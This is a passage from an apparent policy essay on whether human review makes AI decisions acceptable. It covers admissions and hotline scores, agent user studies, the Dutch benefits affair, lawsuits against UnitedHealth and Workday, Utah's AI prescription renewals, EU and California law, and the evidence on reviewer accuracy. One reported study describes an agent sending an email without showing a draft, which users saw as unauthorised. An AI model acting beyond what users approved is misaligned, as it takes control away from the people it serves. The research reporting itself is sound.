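None of these studies shows what would have happened to the same person with a different score. Lee and colleagues tested this at a selective American university that had stopped requiring standardised tests and then introduced an algorithm to help its admissions officers. The algorithm's score, from 1 to 10, was meant to direct officers' attention to promising applications, but the officers made every decision themselves.

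The researchers built two models with the same method and the same kinds of information. They trained one on a single year of past decisions and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants in the 2022 admissions cycle. For each applicant, the officers saw only one of the two scores, chosen at random. They did not know which model it came from and saw no sign of how uncertain it was.

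Lee and colleagues then calculated what they call algorithmic sensitivity:

sensitivity = share admitted when officers saw the higher score − share admitted when they saw the lower one

Among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, this came to 0.42 percentage points (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that which score the officers saw had little effect on their decisions.

That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because very few of these applicants got in. Officers admitted about 4.4% of them when they saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The study can rule out an effect larger than about one percentage point, but one point would be a quarter of an applicant's chance of admission, which would matter to the applicant even if it hardly changed the university's totals. The experiment does rule out that officers followed the score almost automatically. Scores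 of 9 and 10 went with much higher admission rates, so a higher score would then have made a large difference.

Lee and colleagues say their design can't distinguish officers who gave the score little weight from those who took it seriously but knew not to make much of small differences. They also can't say whether the decisions were right, since a university considers too many things at once for there to be a correct list of students to admit.

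The result may not apply where a score comes closer to being a decision. For example, a recruiter's ranked list with a cutoff after the tenth name is closer to a decision than a 7 beside an admissions officer's folder of essays. Lee and colleagues warn that people might respond differently if they lack experience or discretion, or if their employer rewards them for following the algorithm. They cite a 2025 study by Wilson and colleagues in which biased hiring recommendations from a language model altered people's decisions.

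College advisers had more room to use their own knowledge. Georgia State University uses an algorithm to help its advisers decide which students to contact. Lee and colleagues report that advisers in a trial there plausibly drew on information the algorithm lacked for about two-thirds of their interventions.

### Agents that act before anyone objects

Unlike a hotline score, which has no effect until a worker makes a decision, an AI agent can send a message or delete a file itself. Its user may therefore need to step in quickly to prevent a mistake. Research on how people use these agents is much newer, and two of the first studies observed students working with invented data.

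In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages from the user's own computer. After each task, the students answered several questions on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Task | How well it went | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
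| Find a payment deadline among files | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing a draft, and all 20 students named this as the riskiest part of the task, although most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning regret that the agent did something the user would not have authorised, even if it did it well. The schedule produced a smaller version of the same reaction, as eight students were surprised to find that the agent had also saved a file on the computer.

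Whether the email was unauthorised is debatable, since the task was to send one. One student admitted telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have waited for someone to review the text, in case they wanted to add or remove something. People may not know exactly what they are authorising until they see it. A mother who asks an app to "sort out the inhaler" might similarly expect to see the dose before the order goes to the pharmacy.

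Pochampally and colleagues suggest that students objected more to actions that were irreversible and visible to other people than to high stakes. Their comparison is weak, because the agent in the high-stakes task only identified the right file and did not submit it, so the student could still check the answer before anything irreversible happened. Students also thought the email task went worst, so disappointment with the result could explain some of their lower trust, and everyone did the tasks in the same order. The demand for a preview is still convincing, because students wanted one even though they knew the message was going to a test account.

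What people say they want from an agent may not match how they use one. Dizon and colleagues gave 73 undergraduates 16 small jobs in a web application, such as creating a post or deleting a user. One group used only the ordinary menus and forms, another could also ask an AI assistant to do the jobs, and a third was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible.

Students' use of the assistant did not differ significantly with the risk of the task, although the researchers had expected less use for riskier ones. Students sent it an average of 0.39 messages for each deletion, about the same as for each lookup, and 0.25 for each update. About half of the variation in use came from differences between students, and telling a group to rely on the assistant increased use only modestly.

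Dizon and colleagues call the result on risk inconclusive, partly because a count of messages doesn't show how carefully students used the assistant. Students also lost nothing by deleting an invented user. After the assistant finished a job, the application usually opened a page showing the change, which may have made handing over a deletion feel safer. OpenClaw gave no preview of its email, and a page showing what had already happened would not have helped much with a message that nobody could unsend.

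The two studies suggest that students will let an agent act when they can see the result and it affects nobody else, but want to approve a message before it reaches another person. Dizon and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't rely on users to avoid making risky requests, and should build confirmations and ways to undo mistakes into the agent.

### How experience might change the way people check

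Someone new to an agent may want to approve every action, then later let it work and step in only when something looks wrong. This shift makes sense if the person has learned where the agent fails. It also saves a lot of effort, and a person who must approve sixty routine messages a day will probably stop reading them. But neither study of students followed participants beyond one set of tasks, and Pochampally and colleagues leave open whether delegation regret would fade with practice.

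Experience does not always make people rely on a system more. The judges in Virginia used the risk scores less over time. They may have learned that the scores didn't help much, or slipped back into old habits. It is hard to tell which, because judges get poor feedback. A judge may hear about a defendant who commits a crime after a short sentence, but can't find out whether someone sent to prison would have stayed out of trouble. The expert trivia players, who improved with practice, got much better feedback.

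Experience with the work may matter more than experience with the system. The hotline workers in Allegheny had made these decisions for years without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who joined after the tool arrived would do as well when it went wrong. New workers might never learn to read the records unaided. Many doctors fear the same will happen to them.

The hotline workers often made the right decision about a family despite a wrong score, but they had trouble recognizing that the tool was faulty. Each of them saw only one case at a time, and a low score for a worrying family looks like the kind of mistake any tool sometimes makes. Finding the fault required comparing the data used to calculate the scores with the county's records across thousands of cases. The workers' corrections protected some children, but the tool kept producing wrong scores for others.

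## Failures, liability and the legal right to a human decision

Families in Allegheny County couldn't contest the faulty scores because they never saw them. Parents in the Dutch childcare benefits affair knew what the state had decided about them, and many objected, but the wrong decisions took years to correct.

### The Dutch parents

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and reclaims it from parents who turn out not to qualify. From 2013 it used a risk model to help choose which applications its staff should check. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model counted lacking Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that the officials who checked high-scoring applications did not learn the reasons for the scores. The authority could then make a parent who had made a small mistake repay a whole year's benefit. It wrongly treated many such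 parents as fraudsters.

The affair is better evidence about human review than about AI deciding alone, because the model selected whom to check and people made the decisions. It is unclear how many parents the model harmed, since the harsh repayment rule came from how the authority and the courts read the law, and some parents fell under suspicion through investigations of childcare agencies.

Parents could file an objection with the authority and then go to court. For years this rarely helped, because the highest administrative court accepted the repayment rule until October 2019. Appeals can correct a misapplied rule, but they do little for people ruined by a rule that the courts accept.

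Roughly 69,000 people have applied for redress, and the state has since recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims. According to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026), a Dutch government announcement, these victims have got back the benefit that the authority wrongly reclaimed, and each receives at least €30,000. In February 2026 about 7,400 parents were contesting their assessments.

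Parents who lost a home or a job can claim extra compensation. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) reports that about 19,000 had claimed it by March and 3,300 had received it. Some 9,000 were waiting for a committee that would have needed another 15 years to help them all, so the government asked them to choose a faster route, either a digital portal where parents list their losses or a foundation that first listens to their story.

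The portal can make an offer within a month, while the foundation takes about three months and has waiting lists in some regions. Four in five parents choose the foundation anyway, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*. Unlike survey respondents, these parents give up time to have a person hear them. But they have unusually good reasons to avoid another government system, and some may be following a lawyer's advice. The foundation handles about 300 claims a month and would need to handle at least 675 for the government to meet its end-of-2027 target.

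Some of the people harmed had not dealt with the authority themselves. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable to three children of one mother. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* reports that the authority reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000 from her, part of it rightly, and seized so much of her wages that she kept €1,359 of her €3,718 gross monthly pay. She later received €197,092 and says all of it went on debts.

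The benefit rules protect the parent who applies, so the court relied instead on the state's duty to consider children's interests. It called the family's case exceptional, and other children will have to prove their own losses. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, have since put parliamentary questions to the government about the ruling.

### UnitedHealth and the patients who did not appeal

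Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and then his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. This account comes from *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of health insurers. His estate and other plaintiffs are suing over nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient with about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need.

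The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors to deny care. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions, and the court has not yet decided the question.

The complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal when they receive a denial, and that about 90% of those appeals succeed. According to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI*, the plaintiffs call this a "90% error rate", but the figures don't establish the error rate for all denials. Of every 1,000 denials, two would be appealed and the other 998 would not be re-examined, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the other denials is probably below 90%, though it could still be high.

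HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that private Medicare plans, which cover mostly older Americans, denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients appealed against about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. The plans therefore reversed nearly one in ten of all their denials. This is a minimum for the share that would be reversed on appeal, because patients never challenged almost nine in ten.

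These figures cover many insurers and kinds of care, whether or not an algorithm was used. For stays in skilled nursing facilities, federal investigators found that about 95% of appealed denials ended in approval, compared with 97% for requests that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth processed. The difference is small, so the high reversal rate may reflect how insurers handle nursing care in general more than anything specific to nH Predict.

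A patient may not appeal an insurer's decision because she is too ill, doesn't know that she can, or assumes she would lose. An insurer that looked only at its own records might wrongly conclude that nearly every patient had accepted its decision. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth counted on patients not appealing.

Employees may also have had little room to disagree with the tool. According to the newsletter, internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If the target applied to each patient, a 20-day prediction would leave about five hours' leeway, which is far too little if a nurse sees that the patient cannot yet stand.

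In the surviving claims, the plaintiffs say UnitedHealth broke its contract by using AI, because its policy documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over documents on how the tool works, how the company rewards the staff involved, and whether it designed the tool to replace doctors' decisions (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc*, US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026). She did not require it to disclose the tool's data, rules or source code. The order also cites a Senate investigation's finding that the company's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That finding doesn't show how many of the extra denials were wrong.

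The case is still at an early stage for one that began in 2023. The plaintiffs say customers overpaid for insurance that did not include the promised review. On 1 September 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence to invoke the "filed rate" doctrine, which restricts lawsuits over prices a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs' brief in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026) had opposed the amendment. In May the court gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask that the case cover all affected members, and told both sides to be ready for trial by December 2027. It has since extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose new dates for others.

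### Mobley and the rejection at 1:30 in the morning

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's recruiting software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at about 1:30 in the morning on a weekend. He concluded that a bot had turned him down, according to the Financial Express article *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*. The employer could instead have scheduled the email after a person decided, and Mobley had no way to find out which had happened. He sued Workday in 2023.

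Mobley and the other plaintiffs allege that the software disadvantages older, Black and disabled applicants even without considering those traits directly. For example, it could mark someone down for a gap in employment caused by illness. One plaintiff, Jill Hughes, says she was told in some rejections that she lacked a minimum requirement she actually met. If she is right, a recruiter who listened to her could have corrected the mistake in minutes.

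Workday says its technology looks only at job qualifications. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson adds that the tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control. UnitedHealth makes a similar argument about nH Predict. Both companies thus cite, as part of their defence, the human control that reassures people in surveys. No court has determined how much control anyone exercised in either case.

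In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday could be acting as an agent of the employers, but she dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. On 22 June 2026 she rejected most of another attempt to dismiss claims, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). She dismissed only a claim about Asian American applicants, on procedural grounds. Claims under California law can go ahead even for people who applied elsewhere, because the plaintiffs allege that the screening decisions originated in Workday's California operations. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* stresses that this was not a ruling on the merits; no court has found that the software discriminates.

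A victory would probably come too late to get Mobley any of those jobs. It might do more for later applicants, because one change to Workday's software could affect hiring at many employers. A lawsuit on behalf of many people can also uncover a pattern that a single rejected applicant can't see.

### Utah hands over prescription renewals

Utah set conditions before it let an AI system renew prescriptions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the system checks a patient's prescription history, asks clinical questions and refers uncertain cases to a doctor. It covers 190 common medicines and excludes pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injectables. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the system is meant to renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor, except in cases it refers.

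Reviewing 250 renewals can reveal common mistakes but may miss rare ones. Suppose the doctors catch every harmful renewal and find none. The highest harmful rate p that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

(1 − p)^250 = 0.05

This gives p ≈ 1.2%, or about one renewal in 83. The review also counts renewals by class of medicine, not by type of patient. If one request in 200 concerns a child who has just left hospital, a batch of 250 would include one or two such children, and quite possibly none.

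TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the first five months of results, converted below to shares of all requests.

| What the software did | What the reviewing doctor thought | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 66% |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information | 6% |
| Referred the case to a doctor | Agreed | 19% |
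| Referred the case to a doctor | Thought this too cautious | 9% |

Without review, about one in 15 requests would have gone to the pharmacy even though a doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result. Some of those renewals would no doubt have been harmless. But the doctors judged each case on information the AI had gathered, so their agreement with it can't show how often an important record was missing. They also worked for Doctronic.

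Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the programme in April 2026, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only after the launch. The board argued that a prescription renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement about side effects, doses and interactions. The state's AI office replied that the pilot was still in its first phase, with a doctor reviewing every recommendation. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July the board still wanted the pilot halted.

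In the same month, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Utah had waived legal requirements that would have barred the system, and that the federal Food and Drug Administration had signalled it would not intervene. The regulators allowed the pilot over the objections of the professionals, who, like most doctors, had wanted a say beforehand. Headlines about an AI renewing prescriptions "without a doctor" described the plan more than the first phase. The five-month results don't show whether patients would accept renewals that no doctor reviews.

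Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the system to the same standard as a physician. An injured patient is therefore more likely to be able to collect compensation, though someone would still have to establish who was at fault. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability if errors injure patients. She also fears that the company could later change the tool significantly without the scrutiny it faced at the start.

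### When the nearest human takes the blame

As long as a doctor reviews every prescription renewal, she is an obvious person to blame for a bad one. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company that built it.

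One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious errors, but Elish argues that blaming them hides how automation had shaped their skills and the situation they faced. The same argument applies to a doctor with sixty renewals in her queue. She has formal authority over each one, but somebody else chose the software, the records it reads and the number of requests she must clear in an hour.

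Experiments with mock jurors suggest that overruling an AI carries its own legal risk. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after she accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. People judged her more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual care, she gained no similar benefit from rejecting the advice and giving standard care.

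In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues told participants about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had detected the problem than if the radiologist had worked without AI. If the AI had missed it too, they were not clearly less likely to side with the patient than if the radiologist had worked without AI.

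A doctor who expects jurors to think this way has a reason to follow the AI even when she doubts it. This could weaken the safeguard that patients in surveys rely on, since they accept AI decisions because a doctor can overrule them. The experiments are only a rough guide to real trials, though, because participants read short scenarios alone, without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case. The patient was also harmed in every scenario. When a doctor prevents harm by rightly overruling an AI, there is no lawsuit, so no jury can credit her for the decision.

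Clearer liability rules could reduce this pressure if they held hospitals and developers responsible for what each controls. Mobley is similarly trying to hold a developer responsible by suing the maker of the screening software instead of the employers that rejected him.

### What the law grants

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

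Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation can try to avoid it by claiming that a person made the decision. Courts have limited this defence. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same year, an Amsterdam appeal court found that human involvement in Uber's dismissal of some drivers was little more than symbolic. Article 15 also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions.

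The EU's AI Act covers more decisions in which a person takes part, but only those involving AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, staff management and public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. Under Article 26, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must inform workers and others affected. Article 86 gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

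In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI, including those in Articles 14 and 26. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk category, so people will probably have to wait for that too.

California's governor signed the No Robo Bosses Act on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the result using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, an employer can't use a result the reviewer can't corroborate. The Act does not define "primarily", so employers have a reason to argue that the system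 played a smaller part.

The employee must receive a written notice that includes a contact person, and she can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. In 2025, California's governor vetoed a wider bill that would also have covered hiring and promotion (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*).

| Law | Explanation | Intervention before the decision takes effect | Correction afterwards |
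|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Through Article 15 | Restricts decisions with no human involvement | Human intervention and a right to contest, in contract and consent cases |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Helps the overseer interpret the output | The overseer can override or stop the system | None for the person affected |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Notice that the organisation uses AI | A competent overseer with authority | None for the person affected |
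| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | None | None |
| California's Act | A notice, and the employee's data on request | A person must corroborate the result | A contact person, but no appeal procedure |

Another California law, signed the same day, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. Utah's planned final stage could therefore be hard to copy in California.

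These oversight rules would have given Mobley only limited help. California's Act doesn't cover hiring, so he would still have to sue for discrimination. A European applicant in his position should eventually be able to demand an explanation under Article 86, but that article doesn't require the employer to reconsider. To get the decision reconsidered, he would need Article 22, and the employer could argue that it doesn't apply because a recruiter had looked at the list.

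## Whether human review is a good reason to accept an AI decision

The new laws, like most people in the surveys, treat a human reviewer as the thing that makes an AI decision acceptable. Few people spell out why, but the reasoning seems to go like this:

1. AI systems make mistakes.
2. A person who can step in will catch enough of those mistakes.
3. So people have a reason to accept a reviewed AI decision that they don't have for an unreviewed one.

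Nobody disputes the first premise. The second is less obvious, because a reviewer can also overturn correct decisions. The conclusion also assumes that people want a reviewer only for accuracy, but they may have other reasons.

### A reviewer who makes things worse

Suppose, using invented figures, that software decides 1,000 renewal requests and gets 5% of them wrong. A doctor reviews every decision. She catches 40% of the software's mistakes and overturns 3% of its correct decisions. Without the software, she would get 10% of the requests wrong.

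final error rate = 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 5.85%

The software makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. The doctor who reviews them corrects 20 of those mistakes but also changes about 28 of the 950 correct decisions to wrong ones, so her review raises the total to about 58 mistakes. This happens even though she leaves 97% of the correct decisions alone and most people would call her careful. Patients are still much better off than if she had decided everything herself and made 100 mistakes.

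Her review lowers the error rate only if she corrects more decisions than she spoils. If w is the share of correct decisions she wrongly overturns, that means

0.95 × w < 0.05 × 0.4, so w < 2.1%

The limit gets tighter as the software improves. If she still catches 40% of its mistakes, the limits are:

| The software's error rate | Wrongful overrides must stay below |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10% of correct decisions |
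| 10% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 0.4% |

With only two options, this means that more than half of her overrides must be right. In the example, only about 41% are. A clinic could check this without knowing the software's error rate, as long as it could find out whether she or the software was right when they disagreed.

Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as the software gets better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which recruiters using a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters using a deliberately imperfect one. It also describes radiologists whose accuracy on mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when they were shown wrong answers they believed came from an AI. Experience reduced this effect but did not remove it.

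### Experts against formulas

Psychologists have compared expert judgement with statistical formulas for almost a century. Paul Meehl's 1954 book covered about 20 studies, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the expert. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covered 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two were about equal in another 64, and the experts were clearly more accurate in eight. Grove, Zald and colleagues found in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

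The experts usually had more information than the formula. In one early study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades after reading their test results, a personality inventory and an eight-page form, and then interviewing them. An equation that used only an aptitude test and the students' school grades did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men.

This is discouraging for human review, but it tests review only indirectly, because the experts were competing with the formula rather than checking it. A reviewer who is less accurate than the formula overall can still help if she knows which cases she understands better. Grove and Meehl left out some comparisons in which experts could decline to predict the hard cases, since that would have given the experts an unfair advantage, but a good reviewer does something similar when she speaks up only when she is sure.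 *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* also warns that these findings are hard to apply to medical practice, because many of the reviews mix medicine with fields such as finance and education.

Studies of overrides are more relevant. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Huq (2020) cites two in which probation officers changed the risk levels a statistical tool had assigned to offenders, and in both the changes made the predictions less accurate. Some officers may have had reasons other than prediction, as the judges who were lenient with young defendants probably did. But their overrides are poor support for the second premise, which is about catching mistakes.

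### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the first large meta-analysis of people working with AI, covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

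The result depended heavily on which of the two was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both of them, by 0.46 standard deviations over the people alone. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own by 0.54. Two tasks from one study, which used the same design and equally accurate AI, show how this can happen:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
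|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment. If so, human review adds least when the AI is better at the task than the reviewer, which is mainly when people want to delegate to it.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers that hardly overlap with the first set. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Earlier evidence had given some reason to hope that this problem was fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis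 found no overall gain or loss when it considered only experiments from 2022 and 2023.

The update probably contains some mistakes, because AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Its agreement with the earlier analysis is still hard to dismiss. A bigger limitation is that results varied enormously between experiments, so the averages can't predict how well human review will work in a particular clinic.

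In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. People may behave differently when the AI's decision stands unless they object. They would probably overrule the AI less often, so they would reverse fewer correct decisions but also catch fewer errors.

A patient whose alternative is an unaided doctor has good reason to welcome a doctor who uses AI. But when the AI is a better decision-maker than the human reviewer, the evidence suggests that review makes its decisions worse on average, contrary to the common argument for human review.

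### When oversight becomes permission

If reviewers often fail, a law that requires them might do harm by making people feel safe. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, some told officials to use their discretion, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that most evidence suggests people can't reliably do what any of these policies require. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they really were.

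He thinks a worse consequence is that legislators and the public worry less about the algorithm once a person is officially in charge, so an agency can adopt a tool it would otherwise have to fix or abandon. If the tool then harms someone, a front-line official becomes the moral crumple zone and takes the blame.

Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. The court approved of the score because it would improve decisions, but it upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and that it has to change some to improve sentencing.

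Measuring "meaningful" review is also difficult. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* criticizes the GDPR for giving no guidance on how to judge the quality of a review. Under some European and British guidance, according to Green, a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. This could lead reviewers to overrule correct decisions. If the renewal software is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and the doctor feels obliged to overrule it in 100, at least half of her overrides will be mistakes, even if she catches every error.

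Green would instead require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that it improves decisions and that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to approve. This would put the burden of proof on the agency, whereas the common argument for human review rests on the assumption that the reviewer will cope.

Green's general pessimism goes a little too far. He acknowledges that the hotline workers in Allegheny County overrode many of the tool's errors. In the later Colorado trial, children had fewer injuries when teams could see a score and depart from it. In both places, workers knew things about the family that the score left out. The second premise therefore seems true in some workplaces and false in others, which is a good reason to demand evidence from each agency, as Green does.

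### Sending the right cases to a person

A clinic could have only some decisions reviewed. Suppose it could identify 100 of the 1,000 requests that together contained 25 of the software's 50 mistakes, and the same doctor reviewed only those 100. At her usual rates, she would correct 10 mistakes and introduce about two, bringing the total down to 42, because mistakes would be more common in the requests she reviewed. She would also have ten times as long for each request, so her rates might improve.

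Tomašev and colleagues favour this kind of arrangement, in which the amount of oversight depends on how critical and reversible a task is. They also say organisations need to find out how many AI agents one expert can oversee before tiredness causes too many errors. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis offers some support for the arrangement, since combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. That is only a correlation, and the experiments may have differed in other ways.

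The difficulty is choosing the 100 cases. If the software has no record of the boy's hospital stay, it can't flag his request for that reason. The clinic would have to get the information another way, for example by asking every parent whether the child has been in hospital since the last prescription and sending the request to a doctor if the answer is yes.

The clinic could instead review a refusal only if the patient complains. Huq considers this idea through the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official found the mistake. Huq objects that people with bad claims will appeal too, that officials can't easily tell good claims from bad ones, and that wealth and education may determine who appeals. Each appeal that wrongly succeeds could also take help from someone who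 needs it.

This warning is fair for appeals in general but weaker when a document can settle the matter. An official can check whether a background report describes the right woman, and a doctor can check a discharge summary, without judging anyone's honesty.

### Rare mistakes that do great harm

A needless phone call and a child's death each count as one mistake in the error rate. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that keeping people involved may be worthwhile, even when the AI is more accurate on average, if they prevent rare but very harmful errors. In the example, the doctor introduces about 1.4 mistakes for every one she corrects. Her review is still worth having if the mistakes she corrects would have done more than 1.4 times as much harm, on average, as those she introduces. That seems likely for inhalers, since a wrongful refusal usually means only a delay.

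But the 40% of mistakes she catches may not include the serious ones. She might notice every request for the wrong number of days and miss every child whose treatment had changed. Some of her wrongful refusals could also be dangerous, such as one that leaves a boy without an inhaler over a weekend. To use this argument for human review, a clinic would need to know how often its doctors catch serious mistakes. Those are rare, so finding out from ordinary cases would take a long time.

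### Someone who answers for the decision

People may also feel entitled to have someone answer for a decision about them, whatever the error rate. That person has to explain the decision, listen to objections, have the power to change it, and accept responsibility if it was wrong. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, and that it is not enough to say that humans decide badly and machines would do better.

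Huq doubts that this justifies a right to a human decision. He points out that governments already do many things without giving reasons, and that an official who judges someone in a few minutes may humiliate her more than a machine would. Welfare claimants, who often face stigma, might prefer software. He also worries that human decisions are inconsistent. After the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew, almost doubling in some places.

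Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a tool that doesn't rely on flawed data and meets the usual standards of its industry. Regular audits of the whole system would replace most human review of individual cases. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up his position as a demand for better decisions, whoever or whatever makes them. He does not want machines to decide everything, and he thinks they are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element.

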